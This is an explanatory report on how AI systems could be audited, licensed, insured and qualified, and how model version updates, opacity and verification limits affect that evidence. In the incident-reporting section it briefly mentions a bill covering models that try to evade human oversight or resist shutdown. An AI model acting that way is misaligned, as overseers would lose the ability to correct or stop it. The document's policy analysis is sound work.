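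It is unclear whether the accord requires that kind of test. Mascellino says the auditor should assess whether the controls work, which could mean checking records or attacking the system. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like examining the model.

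An audit of a company can reveal what product tests miss, such as whether managers overruled the safety team or hid unfavorable results. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that made their emissions look better under test conditions. An auditor who could read the code and question the engineers might have found the deception that a laboratory test did not. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, cite the case to warn that companies can use internal checks to cover up misconduct.

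The same paper, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also shows that a certificate for good management may reveal little. The researchers interviewed 15 professionals and experts, and many criticized ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Interviewees also thought the link between such standards and better AI was weak.

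Customers may still read an audit as approval of the product. Desai warns that they could mistake a favorable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. In a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

Auditing a company and testing its product together is better than auditing its procedures alone because it provides more information. Desai describes a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI assurance company AIUC that examines a company's controls and runs technical tests on its AI agents, with retests every quarter. Because this approach includes product tests, it is not an alternative to examining the product.

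### Treating AI like a licensed worker

Draft European rules for drug manufacturing would bar AI models from critical uses if they might give different outputs for the same input. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a post on ISPE's blog, Klimas objects that trained people also vary in their answers. Drug companies accept the variation because they define good performance, test workers on known problems, retest them periodically and step in if their work gets worse. Klimas would manage AI the same way, while still validating the surrounding software and treating any retraining of the model as a change.

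The main precedent is the inspection of sterile products for visible defects. Inspectors miss some defects, and the same inspector may reject a cracked vial one day and accept it the next. Under a method named after Julius Knapp, people inspect the same test vials many times to measure how often they reject each one. Suppose they reject three cracked vials 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, an average of 80%. An automated system would then have to reject those vials at least 80% of the time on average, without rejecting too many good ones.

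Klimas wants to apply this to other tasks, using test cases chosen to expose failures and pass marks that reflect the possible harm. Some uses might remain off limits, such as irreversibly releasing a batch or running any control without human oversight or an independent check.

Pilots and reactor operators are examples of how licensing works in jobs where mistakes can kill people. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flight time, a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft, and regular checks throughout their career. A reactor operator must pass a written exam and an operating test, and the license covers only a specified plant. The operator takes another operating test every year and must renew the license after six years. Both professions also limit authority by rank, so a new airline pilot flies under a captain, and a senior operator supervises the reactor's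 controls.

A hospital could treat its medical summarizer much the same way. At first, a doctor would check every summary. After several thousand good ones, the hospital might let the model send routine summaries unchecked, but still require a doctor to approve those for patients with complicated histories. The hospital would not need to list every possible note in advance, just as an airline does not list every emergency before hiring a pilot.

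### Where the comparison breaks down

A licensing exam is too short to prove much by itself. If a pilot handles 20 simulated emergencies correctly, that result alone rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Examiners accept such a small sample because they already know a lot about people. A pilot who can land with one engine can almost certainly tell a runway from a road. Tiredness and stress impair people in familiar ways, so airlines limit working hours.

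Examiners lack this background knowledge about a new model, which might pass every difficult case and then make a mistake no trainee would make. They can partly compensate by testing it on 10,000 cases overnight, which they couldn't do with a pilot, but they can only include the kinds of cases they think of.

People also have personal reasons to be careful, which an AI model lacks. A pilot who makes a serious mistake may lose their license or die in the crash. Klimas answers that management remains responsible for an AI system's mistakes, as it does when staff are unqualified or poorly supervised. But that doesn't give the model a reason to be careful, so the company has to guard against mistakes through its own checks.

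The biggest difference is that copies of a model all have the same weaknesses. Suppose a company has 50 production lines, each with its own inspector, and each inspector has a 2% chance of being unable to recognize a new kind of crack. On average, one line will let those cracks through. If all 50 lines use one model with the same 2% chance, the average is still one, but either none of the lines or all 50 will let the cracks through.

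This is another case of common-cause failure. It also weakens supervision, because a second copy of a model may miss every crack the first one missed. Klimas concedes that when AI behaves unpredictably, its failures can be "more abrupt, more systemic" than human ones. But copying also lets the company correct a fault on all 50 lines at once.

The comparison with workers therefore gives good reason to test a model repeatedly and expand its authority gradually, but little reason to accept a short exam or use one copy of a model to check another.

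### Liability, insurance and incident reports

Supporters of the third approach worry that requiring approval would delay beneficial products. If a medical model could prevent 100 deaths a month, 1,200 people it could have saved would die during a year-long review, so the review would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least as many deaths. The people who died waiting would be hard to identify, so a regulator would face less blame for their deaths than for approving a harmful product. The developer might also have replaced the model by the time the review ended.

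Companies sometimes improve safety without an order from a regulator. Groves and colleagues give the example of Volvo, where an engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo tested the belt and let other manufacturers use the design. Britain required carmakers to fit belts from 1965, but did not require drivers to wear them until 1983. The example supports letting companies innovate first, but the long delay before drivers had to wear belts suggests that laws still mattered.

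Liability gives companies a financial reason to take care, but that reason is weaker when a disaster could cost more than they own. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct had risked a catastrophe. Suppose a weakness in a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same weakness has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident, setting the extra damages for that accident at $10 billion would make the company's expected payment $1 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

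This is a clever way to make companies consider a disaster before it happens. But the court would need a credible estimate of the one-in-1,000 chance, which requires much of the same evidence as qualification does. The company might also be unable to pay $10 billion.

Insurers could check companies before any harm occurs, because careless policyholders cost them money. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that insurers already consider a company's assurance practices when deciding on coverage. An insurer that offered a lower premium for a thorough audit would reward careful developers even if their customers couldn't tell them from careless ones.

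Insuring hospitals that use AI is riskier when they share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If every hospital uses the same model and its failures affect them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. It might respond by excluding AI from its policies, leaving the hospitals or their patients to bear the loss.

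Incident reports can reveal a danger before it causes serious harm. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes a US bill that would require developers of certain models to report specified incidents within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one had occurred. These would include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and the theft of a model's learned parameters.

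The 737 MAX shows the limits of relying on incident reports. A Lion Air crew survived the MCAS fault the night before the same aircraft crashed, so a seven-day reporting deadline would have been too slow. The crash alerted the whole industry, but an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX still crashed 132 days later. Liability and incident reports work best when early failures are mild and companies can correct them quickly. They come too late to replace evidence gathered before use if the first failure could kill hundreds of people.

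### Who would do the auditing?

All of these approaches create work for auditors, but customers cannot easily tell which auditors are good. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. Some organizations offer certificates of competence in AI assurance, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, has accredited none of them. The roadmap also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

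The interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study agreed that auditors need common standards but disagreed about who should write them, and several suggested their own organizations. A poor standard can also lead auditors to measure the wrong thing. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, using a ratio that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that picked 10% of each group at random would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless for finding good workers.

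Another problem is whether auditors are independent of the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues call an auditor with a contract with the company it audits a "second party", and reserve "third party" for an auditor without such a contract, perhaps one appointed by a government. By that definition, the auditors the accord's signatories hire will be second parties. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a separate board oversees the auditors of public companies.

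Auditors also need access to documents, training data or the inner workings of a model, depending on the job, and companies may refuse it to protect trade secrets. One technical solution is a secure environment where an auditor can run tests without seeing or copying everything. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls for agreed rules on such access.

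Outside testing can be fast. The AI Security Institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The Star. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator with the power to demand access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm.

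Britain's roadmap starts with auditors' skills. The department decided that it was too early to certify audit methods, partly because doing so might suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also decided that there were too few standards for accrediting firms. The plan does not include certifying AI products. A consortium launched in June 2026 has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and list the information they require from clients. The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. A professional certificate would come later, so companies hiring auditors this December cannot rely on one.

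There is also little evidence on whether this kind of oversight works. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports the institute's finding that British policymakers have focused on creating principles and voluntary commitments and paid far less attention to their effects. One way to find out would be to test auditors the way drug companies test vial inspectors, by planting known faults in a company's systems and counting how many each auditor finds.

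## Whether evidence survives a change of version

A qualification covers one configuration. If a hospital spends months testing a language model that summarizes patients' notes, and the supplier then replaces the model, the hospital has to decide how much of its evidence still counts. In drug manufacturing, according to Mullan and colleagues, a qualified system should stay as validated unless the company changes it through change control and requalification. Many AI users assume instead that a newer version from the same supplier will do at least as well as the old one, so they can switch without a new test.

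### Weeks against years

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, version 3.6 on July 21, version 3.7 on August 13 and version 3.8 on September 2. It released its larger models just as quickly. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), counted the model released on November 18 as Google's fourth in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, followed by Fable 5.1, and then Fable 5.2 on November 9.

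Providers also withdraw old versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice and sets the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2 a year after its release. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized ones, and sometimes only two weeks for previews.

| Provider | Recent withdrawal | What happens to later requests |
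|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 | They fail |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 | The standard service rejects them |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash: release on August 13, 2026, withdrawal by October 8 | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically |

Approval in regulated industries can take years. Avionics software has to wait for the aircraft's certificate, which took from 2012 to 2017 for the 737 MAX. Inspectors were still waiting for an acceptable safety case for Sizewell B's protection software in 1991, and the reactor started up in 1995. Even testing a single component can take longer than the interval between two AI model versions. The oven stage for the pressure transmitter described earlier took 40 days. A laboratory that began it on the day Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash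 would have finished three days before version 3.8 came out, with the radiation, earthquake and steam tests still to do.

### Why a changed line is easier to assess than a changed model

After classifying a change, an aircraft manufacturer can keep its evidence for the parts the change does not affect. Suppose engineers raise the angle limit in the stabilizer code from 12 to 13 degrees. They use requirements traceability to find the requirement behind the changed line and the tests that cover that requirement. They rerun those tests, add some near the new limit, and look for other functions that use the same number. They can also compare the old and new machine code to confirm that nothing else has changed.

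Knowing exactly what changed isn't always enough. Boeing's engineers knew how they had changed MCAS and still misjudged the effect on pilots. Statistical evidence is also harder to keep than evidence from reviews, because the count of failure-free runs normally restarts after a change. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Martyn Thomas, 2020) allows an exception only if engineers can show formally that the change cannot affect reliability.

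Engineers can rarely show which of a neural network's test results will still hold after it is retrained. A tiny model might rank sentences in a patient's notes by the score 0.4m + 0.6r, where m is 1 if the sentence mentions a medicine and r is 1 if it describes a recent event. If the model leaves out too many medicines, the developer might raise 0.4 to 0.7. That raises the score of every sentence that mentions a medicine, including ones the model was right to leave out, and these may push a recent fall out of the summary. A large model has billions of such numbers, and retraining can adjust most of them at once. The developer can list every number that changed but can't work out from the list which answers will change.

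### What happened when researchers compared versions

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. They used two prompts. With one, the model gave the grade directly. With the other, it rated how well the passage answered a set of questions, and the ratings were converted to a grade.

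Newer versions were not consistently better. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time on one dataset, while its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched it only 35.6% of the time. With the question-based prompt, the same update raised the score from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company that tested the update with only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

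A new version can also make new mistakes even when its average score improves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher than version 3.1 on both datasets with the direct prompt, yet it got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that the older version had got right. The figure was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 and 28.0% for the update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

The 28.0% must be a share of all judgments, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct ones. GPT-4o mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would lower the score by only 16 points, but the score fell by at least 20. GPT-5 mini therefore failed on almost half of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right.

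To check for random variation, the researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one dataset. The overall scores hardly changed, so chance does not explain the large differences. But the check did not cover individual judgments, so some of the 2.3% could be noise. The models also often disagree with people on this task, which probably means it has many borderline cases that a small change could tip either way. An update might change results much less on a clear-cut task.

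Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, all tasks with definite answers. In one problem, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the weekly income as $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day.

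Average accuracy rose in every update studied. But on one set of programming problems, where the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems each, every one of the five main updates produced a model that failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. These models have seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025, so the rate may be quite different for today's best models.

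Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. On one multiple-choice test, when they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking answers by the new model's confidence rated a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which users normally lack, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Other signals worked better for some programming updates and worse for others. Engineers who revise ordinary code know where to concentrate their retesting, but these results don't give AI users a comparable guide.

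### Changes outside the model

A summarizer's configuration includes the prompt, the tools the model can use, the documents it searches, and the software that runs it. Any of these can change while the model's parameters stay the same.

On September 17, 2026, Google replaced a version of its Antigravity agent, which writes code and manages files. The old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a stated range of lines. Customers who ran the tools on their own computers had to adapt their software, and Google shut the old agent down 18 days later. The new agent's most obvious hazard is replacing the wrong lines, and tests of the old agent would provide little evidence about that risk.

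Providers are also phasing out the temperature setting, which determines how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Testers often set it to zero to make results more repeatable. Google deprecated the setting in July. Anthropic removed it from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026, and now recommends guiding the model through the prompt. Without the setting, a drug company would find it harder to get identical outputs for identical inputs, as the draft European rules require for critical uses. Yu and colleagues note that even at a temperature of zero, hidden differences in how a provider distributes requests among its computers can change the output.

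The documents may change most often. If the summarizer checks doses against the hospital's list of approved medicines, a pharmacist who corrects the list changes the configuration that passed qualification. Nobody would repeat the whole qualification for each correction. The hospital could instead qualify the procedure for updating the list, with a check on each new entry, and test the summarizer on a range of possible lists. This works because someone can read the list and see what changed.

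### Thirty thousand summaries

Suppose the hospital will accept no more than one dangerous summary in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 summaries without a dangerous one. A new version needs another 30,000 unless the hospital can justify carrying over the earlier evidence.

Running the model is easier than the rest of the work, most of which people have to do. At two minutes per summary, one copy would need about six weeks, but a thousand copies in parallel would finish in an hour. The prices and times below are invented, but they illustrate how the money would be spent.

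| Work | Assumption | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 10 cents per summary | $3,000 |
| Obtaining representative notes | 3 minutes each to select, anonymize and check, at $50 an hour | $75,000 |
| Judging the summaries | Two clinicians, 5 minutes each, at $100 an hour | $500,000 |

Computing is about 0.5% of the total. The judging takes 5,000 hours, so 20 clinicians working full time would need just over six weeks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for eight weeks.

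More money would not solve every problem with this test. If each clinician independently rejects 3% of good summaries by mistake, the two will disagree about some 1,750 summaries even if the model is perfect. They will also both reject about 27 good ones, and the test allows no failures, so the hospital would need a panel to review every rejection. A good model can also fail because of a real mistake. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 summaries on average, its error rate is a third of the permitted rate, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 summaries without one.

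The hospital could reuse its marked answers by running the new version on the same notes and asking clinicians to judge only the summaries that differ in substance from ones they have already accepted. If a tenth differ, the judging costs $50,000 instead of $500,000. For a model that turns spoken radio frequencies into numbers, a computer can find the differences exactly. But two summaries of the same notes will nearly always use different words, so a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning changed. A second language model could do that cheaply, but Yu and colleagues, who studied this kind of automated judge, recommend checking it against people after every update. Reusing the notes also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

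### Pinning, test suites and staged release

The simplest remedy is version pinning, which means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. Google's label for its latest Flash model pointed to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to 3.5 Flash from May, so customers who used the label changed models without editing anything. Pinning prevents this only while the provider keeps the pinned version running. Customers who had pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash now get 3.8. For qualification, such a substitution is worse than a failed request, because the system keeps working and people may not notice that the evidence no longer applies.

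Promises to keep a version available can also be short-lived. In September, Google said it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", though only to customers who had already used them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that on December 1 Google announced upcoming deprecations and automatic routing affecting those models and Gemini 4 Argon, which was then seven weeks old.

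A company can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers for as long as it likes. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown. An aircraft manufacturer would need one of these arrangements, since a model with a guaranteed life of one year could disappear long before the aircraft entered service. Pinning a version also has a safety drawback, because the customer keeps faults that the developer has since fixed.

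A company can make updates less risky with an automated regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that it runs on every new version before switching, as both OpenAI and Anthropic advise. Even a small suite will usually catch an update that breaks many answers. If a new version breaks 28% of answers, the chance that ten independent tasks all pass is under 4%. But a suite of 1,000 tasks will miss a new fault that affects one task in 10,000 about 90% of the time. The suite should also compare the old and new answers one by one, because the average can rise while some answers get worse. The testing tools can change too. OpenAI made its evaluation service read-only, scheduled its shutdown for November 30, 2026, and told customers to move to another product.

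A staged release, like the one proposed for self-driving cars, limits the harm from a fault that the suite missed, but it takes time. A hospital that produces 200 summaries a day needs 150 days to accumulate 30,000, almost exactly the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The old version also has to remain available as a fallback. Sheng and Lu tested a permanent fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of tasks to the old model. The old model gets some tasks wrong that the new one gets right, so the fallback clearly helped in only one of their three examples, where it raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

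### Change plans approved in advance

The US medical-device regulator has the most developed legal answer. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, including changes significant enough to have needed one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

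- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the device should have afterward.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

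A plan can cover both automatic updates and ones that people make. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains, in discussing the August 2025 version of the guidance, that a plan does not give a device general permission to learn on its own, acquire new uses or replace its model freely. An international forum of device regulators took a similar position in August 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the forum requires changes to stay within the software's original intended use and expects most revisions of a plan to need new authorization.

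Few manufacturers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found authorized plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One possible reason is that many don't intend to change their models much. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, says manufacturers generally lock such devices after authorization.

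An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a serious lung disease from CT scans, is an example of what a plan can allow. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which added a second neural network and three inputs: age, sex and lung capacity. The study tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 41.0% of those cases and version 2 detected 44.6%. Among patients without the disease, the share correctly ruled out rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

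Under the plan, version 2 had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It passed easily, since the plausible range for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. But 10 points is generous for a test that detects 41% of cases, because an update could lose almost a quarter of those detections and still pass. The manufacturer, whose staff helped write the paper, also reused the patients from version 1's authorization study. That made the comparison precise, but repeated updates could gradually become tailored to those 300 people. Comparing updates with the version the FDA authorized is a good safeguard. If each update only had to come within 10 points of the one before, three updates could together lose nearly 30 points.

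The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless it defined the change in advance during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

These plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model and has one use for it. A hospital that builds a summarizer on Gemini can't describe the next modification, because Google decides what to change. Google could write such a plan, but it doesn't know about the hospital's notes. A contract could divide the work by requiring Google to give notice of each change and keep the old version running while the hospital tests the new one. Eight weeks would be too short for the test described above.

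### What would settle the question

The two studies show that we can't assume a new version preserves the old one's correct answers. Neither measured failures as rare as one in 10,000, so they don't show whether a reliable system usually stays reliable after an update. If it does, an assessor could give the old version's record substantial weight and require much less new testing.

Researchers could find out by running a cheap suite of perhaps 1,000 tasks on each of a series of updates to current models, then testing every version in full with fresh tasks and human judges. This would show whether updates that pass the suite also pass the full test. The 3/n rule applies to updates as well as to tasks. If 60 updates in a row passed both, researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about one in 20 updates that pass the suite would fail the full test, provided that future updates resembled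 those 60. At the pace of Google's Flash models between May and September 2026, 60 updates would take almost six years, or about a year and a half across four such product lines. A few updates that passed the suite but failed the full test would show much sooner that full retesting is needed.

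## Whether a system with opaque internals can be qualified

A supplier can list every parameter that an update changed without knowing which answers will change. Opacity is also a problem for the first qualification, because a reviewer who opens the model's file finds millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of why they have those values. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see the numbers.

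### What reviewers lose

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give an example small enough to read. Their network has one input, two hidden units and one output, and it always returns its input unchanged. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. One version of such a network would be

output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

An input of 3 gives 3 − 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3. A reviewer can see that one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. But training could just as well produce 0.5 × max(0, 2x) − 4 × max(0, −0.25x), which gives the same outputs. No requirement specifies 0.5 or 4, and neither number is right or wrong by itself.

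In a large network, each weight affects many different answers. If a runway detector has to work in haze, engineers can't point to the weights that satisfy that requirement. Without this link, called requirements traceability, they can't start from a requirement and look for missing behavior, or start from the weights and look for behavior nobody asked for. Measuring structural coverage doesn't help, since one input exercises the whole network.

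Unrequested behavior is probably the more dangerous gap. *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, describes the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. An applicant has to show that the stated behavior is what people want, that the system behaves as stated, and that any part the stated behavior doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. For ordinary code, a reviewer can support the last claim by looking for lines that trace to no requirement, but a neural network has no separate lines to check in this way.

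A case study in the same paper suggests that good process evidence doesn't remove the doubt. The system identifies the devices connected to an aircraft's computers. Its development followed EASA's process, including learning assurance, and it met key certification objectives. Luettig and colleagues still found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument for the machine learning, when they applied the Overarching Properties.

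### The comparison with medicines

Regulators approve some products that nobody fully understands. Researchers still don't know exactly how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder, but the FDA approved it in 1970 because trials showed it worked. Trials might also be able to qualify an opaque neural network.

The comparison with drugs is strongest for a frozen model with one task. A tablet's composition stays the same after approval, and a trial can recruit people much like those who will take it. Similarly, a hospital could test one version of its summarizer on a random sample of its own notes, or randomly assign doctors to work with or without it and compare their mistakes.

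But trials support much weaker claims than aviation needs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the 3/n rule shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one in 1,000. If ten million people later take the drug, as many as 10,000 could have that side effect. Some dangers also take years to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

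Drug regulators accept these risks partly because the patient who bears them also gets the benefit, and a doctor can stop the treatment. They also know something about the drug before a large trial, because the company has usually studied it in animals, measured how the body absorbs and clears it, and tested several doses. Testers of neural networks have no comparable science for judging which untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

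The medicine case is good evidence that regulators don't need to understand a product's mechanism before they approve it. It doesn't help much with qualifying a function that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

### Proving what a small network will do

For some networks, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs no tester would think of. Suppose a network calculates max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), and engineers need its output never to fall below 1. Each unit is either on, when it passes a positive value, or off, when it gives zero. That leaves four cases:

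| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x is between 0 and 1 | x + (1 − x), which is 1 |
| On | Off | x is 1 or more | x, which is at least 1 |
| Off | On | x is 0 or less | 1 − x, which is at least 1 |
| Off | Off | Never, because x would have to be both 0 or less and 1 or more | None |

Four short checks answer the question for infinitely many inputs. But the number of cases can double with each added unit, reaching 2ⁿ for n units.

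Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units that could be on or off, giving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the property being checked, and at first lets units violate the rule that negative values become zero. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs don't give an answer.

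Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. For those properties, the proofs are better evidence than any number of simulated flights, but they don't cover dangerous situations that nobody specified as properties.

The problem is NP-complete, so engineers should expect the worst cases to take exponentially longer as networks grow. Newer tools are designed to save time by calculating bounds. In the example above, if x is between 0 and 1, each unit's output is also between 0 and 1, so the sum must be between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove much. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 narrows the sum to between 0.5 and 1.5 in each half, and further splits narrow it more. The tool that won the 2025 verification competition combines splitting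 with a more refined kind of bounding.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that the competition used:

| Network | Parameters | Typical property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice for a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
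| Collins Aerospace's estimator of component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate stays within an expected range |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

These are the sizes of the networks that organizers set as problems, and a tool scored nothing on a problem it couldn't settle in time. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That looks too low for recent tools, since at least half the teams voted to be scored on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, and the team that proposed them had to make them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Large language models are also transformers, and they have billions of parameters.

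For images, engineers also struggle to specify what they want to prove. They can describe "close and on a collision course" with five numbers, but no one has a formula that identifies every image containing a runway. Most image proofs therefore cover only slight changes to a particular picture. One benchmark in the competition, for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, adds a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove something about every image this network can generate, but engineers still have to show that those images resemble real camera images.

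### Estimating the failure rate from outside

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for networks too large or too secret for proofs. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer or an outside laboratory would then estimate the failure probability with a method called RoMA, which needs only the network's outputs.

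RoMA starts with one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly disturbed copies within the permitted domain, runs each through the network, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. The Anderson–Darling test then checks whether these scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If they don't, RoMA rescales them with a standard formula and repeats the test. Once the scores fit, it uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence.

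Suppose the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a confidence above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and on a normal curve a score that high occurs about once in a billion times. A tester could calculate this rate from 1,000 copies, though few of them would score as high as 0.35.

The whole saving comes from assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. If testers knew only the average and the standard deviation, the failure probability could be as high as 1/(1 + 6²), or 2.7%. The normality test can reveal a poor fit only among the 1,000 scores, not in the far tail.

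To cover a whole category, such as pedestrians, an extension called gRoMA repeats the process for many images and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far that average could be from the true one. To show with 99% confidence that the true average is at most t above the measured one, testers need

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. If every image in the sample has an estimated failure probability of practically zero, a limit of 1% takes about 23,000 images. A limit of one in a billion takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 73,000 years at a million images per second. The inequality also assumes that each image's estimate is correct, so it doesn't protect against a poor fit to the normal curve.

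Levy and Perl report a comparison of RoMA's estimates with exact counts on 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. The estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and on slightly larger problems it did not finish within 24 hours. These results are encouraging for modest targets, but the 1% may be in percentage points, as was the 0.17% error reported in a similar check on a language model (94.44% against 94.61%). If so, it is ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

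The language model check also revealed a problem with text. When testers imitate typing mistakes by changing single characters, the scores often fail the normality test even after rescaling. The estimates in that check were still accurate, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the domain until the scores pass the normality test, and flagging whatever the certificate leaves out. That would weaken one of the proposal's best features, which is that the authority fixes the domain before the test. A developer who can adjust the domain after seeing the scores has some control over what the test covers.

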